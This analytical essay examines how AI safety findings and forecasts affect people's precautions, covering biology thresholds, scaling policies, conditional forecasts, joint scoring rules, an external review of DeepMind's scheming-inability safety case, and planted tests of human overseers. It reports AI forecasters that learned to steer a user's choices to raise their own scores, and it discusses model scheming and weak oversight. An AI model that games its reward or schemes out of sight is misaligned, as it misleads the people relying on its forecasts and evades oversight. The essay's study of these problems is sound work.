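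Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with help from AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic code. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

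The trial is less reassuring than that headline result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also tested models from mid-2025.

Anthropic did not relax its biology safeguards in response to the trial's results. Four months after they appeared, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes this to the company's own assessments, which found that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. The trial had tested the previous year's models, so its results had little bearing on the decision.

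Anthropic now uses two thresholds for help with making chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It judged that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, had not crossed CB-2. In its main exercise, teams used the model to work on difficult research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

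Other results from the same exercise were less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In 27 of 32 answers, participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below the threshold but doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. He also wants Anthropic to state what result would have crossed the threshold.

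Anthropic kept Fable 5.2's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards for general users, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outside testing also continued when the independent evaluator METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. Their unpaid agreement let Anthropic review and edit the published summary before METR approved it. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had placed that model below CB-2 in September but still gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.

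The unchanged protections are weaker evidence against complacency than they seem. Less than four weeks passed between the judgement on Mythos 5.2 and 5 December. They should also be compared with what Anthropic would have done if it had judged that the model had crossed CB-2. If it would have added protections in that case, the reassuring result led it to leave them unchanged.

The website gentic.news argues that thresholds like CB-2 bias developers towards concluding that a model has not crossed them, because any remaining weakness in the model counts as a reason for that conclusion. It adds that Anthropic applied safeguards to Mythos 5 anyway. A mistaken conclusion does less harm when a developer applies safeguards well before a model reaches the threshold.

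Anthropic loosened some safeguards in 2026. On 7 August it retrained Fable 5's biology filter to send about 85 percent fewer requests to a less capable model. The reason it gave was that the old filter had blocked harmless questions about symptoms and laboratory results, not that the danger was now smaller. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

A change to the cybersecurity filters better fits the pattern of reassurance and relaxation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes rules that allow users to look for software vulnerabilities, the kind of task that had prompted the June order. By then Anthropic had found that much weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had reported, which is a sensible reason to stop blocking such tasks. But users had also complained about the filters, which could explain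 the change just as well.

### Frameworks, staffing and budgets

Developers publish their safety frameworks, so readers should be able to see whether standards slip. In February 2026, the same month Hong and colleagues' results appeared, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. The old version had presented some safety measures as steps Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the new version turned several of these into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will strive to advance but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections when a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds.

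The laboratory trial probably did not cause the change, because the main advocate for it inside Anthropic had been pressing for it for about a year. Competition is a better explanation, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. By Barkett and colleagues' test, version 3.0 therefore looks at least partly like a slip in standards.

Frequent revisions can coincide with findings by chance. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy since September 2023, four of which took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so any finding in those 13 weeks would have fallen within a few weeks of a revision. Two weeks before Fable 5 came out, the last of these versions changed the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The timing justifies a close look at the new wording, but it is not evidence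 that Anthropic moved the threshold to let the model pass.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also updated its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had supported a similar decision about Opus 5.5 by saying that its own measures did not show a sustained doubling. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the decision depends heavily on who interprets the estimate.

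Other developers' frameworks are even harder to interpret. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the developer will accept. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether such changes are legitimate when developers don't explain them. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

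A company's actions may also differ from its written commitments. The Next Web reported, citing Anthropic's August risk report, that the company's biology filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. During those months, anyone who judged the company's precautions by its framework would have overestimated them.

Staffing figures would be more direct evidence, but Anthropic's documents give only a relative one. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company responded to alarm about the model's abilities by moving people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Without knowing how many people moved or what they had been doing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's total safety effort rose or whether some of it was just moved from other safety work.

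Kessler's bureau asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The bureau enforces export controls of every kind, so AI findings may explain little of the request.

None of these records can settle whether reassurance reduces spending on safety. Settling it would require a developer's safety budgets or staff numbers from before and after a reassuring result, and ideally the same figures for a similar developer that had no such result.

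### How much developers are holding back

In Trammell's model, safety work can lead a developer to take more risk only if the developer is holding something back. Anthropic was doing so in spring 2026. It had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release of its Mythos-class model, and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now robust enough.

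Better safeguards therefore led directly to wider use, much as better automatic checking let Anthropic's coding agent work with less supervision. Anthropic says wider use was the purpose. For example, it released Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months, because it used a very broad biology filter instead of waiting for a more precise one.

As with houses behind a levee, total risk may have risen even though each user's access became safer, because there were many more users. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it did, and a full comparison would also have to count the benefits of wider use.

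In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Mythos 5. Withholding it may reflect caution, but a developer may also keep a model private because it costs too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready. Mythos 5.2 came out less than three months after that disclosure.

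The length of testing is similarly ambiguous. METR's observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before the release, but Anthropic may have needed much of that time to finish the model. OpenAI clearly held GPT-5.6 back by limiting its release, but the government had asked it to.

Developers were therefore holding back to some extent in late 2026. Their visible restraint lasted weeks or months, and it limited who could use a model more than whether anyone built it. Under these conditions, safety work could plausibly lead to earlier releases. There is much less reason to think developers were holding back enough for safety work to make a catastrophe more likely overall.

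### GPT-2 and "AI 2027"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger and larger versions over the following nine months. When it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The quiet outcome could mean either that critics were right to call the alarm hype or that the delay had worked. In August 2019 two young researchers published their own copy of the full-sized model, which allows a partial comparison because anyone could use something similar for about three months. No wave of misuse followed, which suggests that withholding the original prevented little harm in that period. However, the copy received less attention, and the delay may have had other benefits, such as giving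 researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic first considered a Mythos-class model too dangerous to release and later made one public, a sequence similar to GPT-2's. The release is not evidence that the earlier alarm was false, because the public version had filters that GPT-2 lacked and Anthropic still limited access to the version with fewer filters.

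The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 while American and Chinese developers race each other. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI exterminates humanity, and in the other, the leading American developer slows down and keeps its systems under control.

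Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked about a pause, he worried that China might not pause too. One interview is not enough to tell whether the scenario changed his mind, but his answer illustrates why its effect is hard to predict. A reader who takes its account of the race seriously has reason to fear both AI that nobody controls and a rival winning the race, and slowing down helps with only the first. Because 2027 has not yet begun, nobody can say whether the forecast is right, wrong or self-negating.

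### Forecasts and investment

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could bring it closer by attracting money. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that models of when AGI will arrive "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". This is plausible because someone who expects AGI in five years has more reason to build a data centre now than someone who expects it in fifty.

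Timing alone cannot show that the forecasts caused the investment. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, which gave researchers a reason to expect AGI sooner and investors a reason to spend more, whether or not they had read any forecasts. To isolate the effect of forecasts, someone would have to find one that changed for reasons unrelated to AI progress, such as a corrected arithmetic error, and see whether investment followed.

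If forecasts drive investment, they also become harder to check. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as useful evidence about the future because they take it to reflect what informed people expect. But if investors are acting on published forecasts, their spending partly reflects those forecasts instead of confirming them. The spending may also make the forecasts self-fulfilling, because more computing power probably speeds up progress, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

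### Polls and the 2026 elections

Americans had become worried about AI by late 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Experiments show that headlines about catastrophe can raise this kind of worry, but polls cannot show how much of it came from forecasts or safety findings. People also had other reasons to be uneasy. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned in the November midterm elections on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters believe they can already see most of these harms.

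Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those that favoured safety rules did well, and the article said strong legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any AI bill it passes would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

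## Ways to issue safety claims that allow for people's reactions

### Conditional forecasts

Instead of putting the pumps' yearly risk at 30 percent without saying what that assumed, the evaluator could have published several figures, each with its condition:

- If the engineers keep reviewing updates as they do now, the chance of damage within a year is 30 percent.
- If a second team reads every update again, it is under 2 percent.
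- If the engineers start to skim and catch only half of the harmful updates, it is 97 percent.

The managers' reaction determines which of these statements applies, but it cannot make any of them false. Conditional forecasts also change how a claim affects what people believe. A manager who had read the third line would have been less likely to credit the good record to the agent alone. Conditional forecasts also work when people act only if a forecast reaches a threshold. When the utilities paid for extra review only if the forecast was 20 percent or more, no single forecast could be correct, but "30 percent without the review, 5 percent with it" was correct whatever they did.

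*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that conditional forecasts would also explain some of the disagreement about AI risk. One forecaster may put the risk at 5 percent and another at 30 percent only because the first expects companies to spend heavily on safety and the second does not.

Readers can still overlook a forecast's condition, as many did with Imperial College's figure of 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain, which assumed that nobody responded to the epidemic. Exaggerated forecasts are also hard to detect, because people can observe the outcome with a response or without one, but not both.

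### Joint scoring rules

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to mislead if the forecaster's reward depends on accuracy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Applied to the pumps, the example has the utilities choose between two safety plans. Plan A gives a 50 percent chance of a year without damage and plan B gives 25 percent, but only the forecaster knows this. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens, so she scores zero if she gave it 100 percent and below zero otherwise.

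If she is honest, the utilities choose plan A and her expected score is −0.69. If she says that plan A offers only a 20 percent chance, they choose plan B, and her expected score rises to −0.56 because plan B's outcome is easier to predict. The utilities never try plan A, so nobody can check her claim about it. Othman and Sandholm proved that when one forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the incentive for such a lie. A rule could give higher scores for good outcomes, but then somebody would have to put a value on every outcome in advance.

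Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and paying each one the difference between her own score and the average of the others' scores. In one version, the utilities act on the most favourable forecast they receive for each plan. The table shows what the first of two forecasters can expect if the second is honest.

| First forecaster's report | Plan chosen | Her score | Rival's score | Her reward |
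|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | A | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Plan A has a 20% chance | A | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Plan B has a 60% chance | B | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.25 |

A forecaster no longer benefits from steering the utilities towards the more predictable plan, because doing so raises the rival's score too. If both forecasters told the same lie about plan A, either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Hudson proved that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only those in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss can achieve this.

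Hudson had AI forecasters in mind and tested the idea on small models in an invented environment with eight possible actions. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the simulated user's choice of action. Their forecasts improved for the chosen actions but got worse overall, and the user stopped benefiting. Models trained against a rival kept improving on all these measures.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but no two evaluators of an AI system do. The rule also offers little reward for accuracy about plans that nobody would choose, and it cannot cancel outside incentives, such as an evaluator's hope that a developer will hire her again. If the conditions are vague, forecasters can also still steer the decision somewhat. In Hudson's example, a professor choosing where to have lunch gets a forecast for each restaurant, but forecasters can still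 influence what the professor orders.

### Outside review of a safety case

Safety cases can also leave out conditions. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to do this a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini had fallen short in tests of these abilities.

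*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

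It was also unclear how long the safety case was meant to stay valid. This is a serious gap, because the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate the safety case. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use.

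The reviewers' counterexamples are less convincing. They point out that, without any stealth, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The second loss falls below their own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, and someone who plants a fault on purpose may have more to hide. The examples do show that a single change with enormous consequences can pass ordinary checks.

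The argument about stealth also assumes that people are watching the model, but the reviewers found no adequate description of how they do it. A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), explains why this matters to other companies: "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". A company that relied on DeepMind's conclusion without DeepMind's oversight would repeat the pump managers' mistake.

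Outside review can correct decision-makers' beliefs before they act. The April 2026 review came too late to affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, since it appeared ten months after the model card. A three-month review would also take longer than the gap between Anthropic's recent Fable releases. The reviewers worry that public criticism may discourage developers from publishing safety cases. A favourable review, on the other hand, may lead people to relax, as the Ministry of Defence did when it relied on QinetiQ to check the Nimrod's safety case.

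### Claims that lapse

In the later paper, Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The safety case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss above $10 million, over the next three months. Part of the argument applies only to a particular version of the model, with particular permissions and supporting software. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company repeats its checks.

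A safety claim that applies only under the conditions that justified it changes how people's belief in the claim affects their precautions. If they change the system, they are no longer entitled to rely on the old result.

RobotCorp's conditions do not cover human review, the precaution most likely to weaken. The argument relies on two people reviewing each safety-relevant change, but a cut in their hours would not trigger new checks. Barrett and colleagues list as an open problem that using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and they doubt that more evidence could resolve it. A claim about the pumps could include the reviewers directly by stating that no more than one update in 10,000 does damage, provided that the engineers catch at least 90 percent of harmful updates. If their measured catch rate fell below 90 percent, the claim would lapse and the agent would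 have to stop.

This works only if managers accept the interruption. NASA's managers did not, and kept waiving the launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings. RobotCorp is an invented company, and most of the evidence for its controls does not exist yet, so the example does not test whether real managers would do better.

### Testing whether decision-makers understand

A manager who reads a conditional claim may still miss what it depends on. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should first write a Personal Understanding Statement and support it by passing tests. The tests assess whether the manager can follow the safety argument, explain it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. In one test she defends the argument without AI help, and in another she criticises a plausible but flawed piece of AI-written reasoning. She also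 lists what she does not understand and says whether the decision depends on it.

One question might have exposed the pump managers' error if it had asked them to predict how the damage rate would change if the engineers caught half of the harmful updates instead of 95 percent. Anyone who answered that it would barely change had misread the evaluation.

The team devised such tests during a 12-week trial. Nobody has taken them yet, but writing them made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had helped build. In a large company, a chief executive might have to rely on a chain of other people's understanding, and the paper leaves open how to judge when that is good enough. A manager could also pass every test and then cut the reviewing hours to save money.

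### Limits that hold whatever the evaluation finds

Other measures do not depend on anyone's understanding. RobotCorp's design gives the robots physical limits that no software can override, and runs safety monitoring separately from the agent's code. Governments could similarly limit how capable a system may be or how widely a company may deploy it, and keep those limits in place after a good evaluation.

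Limits on capability prevent developers from responding to extra safety work by building more capable, riskier systems. This is why extra safety work raised the chance of survival in Trammell's model when a law held capability fixed.

A limit on deployment can also contain the damage when people relax. Suppose the utilities may install each update on only a tenth of their pumps until it has run safely for a week. If the engineers grow careless and ten times as many harmful updates get through, but each reaches a tenth as many customers, the total harm is no greater than before. This works only if the faults appear within the week.

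Under a fixed limit, people forgo benefits when a system really has become safer. A limit on one activity can also shift the extra risk to another, as when a company barred from deploying a more capable agent runs many more copies of the old one. If officials can lift a limit after a run of good results, the limit then depends on what evaluations find. Requiring new legislation to lift it would slow that process, but would also make it harder to correct a limit that was wrong from the start.

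### Planted test hazards

Airports face the same problem as the pump engineers, because screeners who rarely see a real bomb tend to stop finding them. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and immediately shows the screener whether she caught the fake. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

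Planting hazards acts on precautions directly, by keeping people attentive and showing managers when attention drops. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the effect on attention with students who searched screens of letters for rare targets. Adding screens with planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent in one experiment and from 68.7 to 74.4 percent in another, with no increase in false alarms. Of seven remedies attempted in earlier work and described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those raised false alarms.

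The students improved only at finding what the experimenters planted. When every planted target was a T, they became no better at spotting an O. Engineers who practised on planted code that shut pumps down might therefore miss code that slowly overheated the pumps. In the experiments where detection rose to 75.6 and 74.4 percent, planted targets appeared on a quarter of the screens. To match that rate, the utilities would have to add more than 2,000 faulty updates a year to their 7,000 genuine updates.

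Measuring engineers' attention takes far fewer planted updates. The utilities receive only about seven harmful updates a year, too few to tell a 95 percent catch rate from a much worse one. If they planted 200 such updates and the engineers caught 190, the true catch rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 91 and 97 percent, and a fall to 50 percent would be obvious within weeks. This would provide the measurement a lapsing claim needs.

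Planting fake threats measures detection accurately only if the fakes are realistic. At the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners caught 88 percent of planted images, but 51 of them later judged about a third of a sample unrealistic, often because no terrorist would hide a weapon there. Screeners who learn to spot fakes may score well and still miss real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners, although that figure and the 88 percent come from different tests. Becker and colleagues mention research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, but performance data from its everyday use are classified.

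Fake phishing emails are a planted test used in ordinary offices. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a health organisation for eight months. Employees who clicked on a fake link either got training on the spot or, in the control group, saw only an error page. The training cut the failure rate by just 2 percent, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Since the control group received the fake emails too, the trial cannot show whether the emails themselves kept people alert. Some emails fooled 1 or 2 percent of recipients and others about 30 percent, so a manager who wanted a flattering catch rate could plant easy faults.

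In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in AI agents' output to check whether the people overseeing the agents notice them. They also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They argue for these measures but do not test them. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that such a test can reveal poor attention, but it did not show that repeating the test would improve attention.

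### Shading a forecast to make people safer

An evaluator may be tempted to publish whatever number produces the safest response. In the threshold example, she could have honestly given both conditional figures instead of always publishing 20 percent. The choice is harder when the honest figure would not prompt any action.

Suppose the true risk without extra review is 15 percent, the utilities pay for review only at 20 percent or more, and the review would cut the risk to 3 percent. The evaluator prevents 0.12 damaging years on average by publishing 20 percent. But if the utilities find out, they may ignore her next four warnings. If heeding each warning would have cut a yearly risk from 30 to 5 percent, ignoring all four leads to one more damaging year on average. On these numbers, the exaggeration does more harm than good if the chance of discovery is above 12 percent. That chance may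 well be higher for AI evaluations, since other people can often repeat the tests, as Anthropic did with those behind the June 2026 order.

The calculation leaves out the harm to other forecasters. If readers learn that evaluators routinely report 15 percent as 20, they will read an honest 20 as 15 and do too little. Evaluators would then have to exaggerate more to get the same response.

It also leaves out the wrong done to the people deceived. The utilities may have chosen 20 percent because they think that, below that level, review costs more than it saves. If they alone would pay for the damage, the evaluator is overriding their judgement about their own money. The case for shading is stronger if the damage would fall mainly on customers who had no say in the threshold, but those customers also lose a source they could trust.

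Deliberately understating a forecast is usually more dangerous than overstating it. An evaluator might understate a system's abilities because she fears the truth would start a race between developers. If she has misjudged their reaction, people will drop precautions they need, and the false figure will make the mistake harder to notice.

Forecasters can often encourage caution without saying anything false, as the cautiously worded immunity message did. An evaluator who thinks 15 percent is too high a risk can publish 15 percent, add that review would cut it to 3 percent, and argue openly that the utilities should act at a lower threshold. The utilities may refuse, but they will have less reason to doubt her next forecast than if she had overstated the risk.
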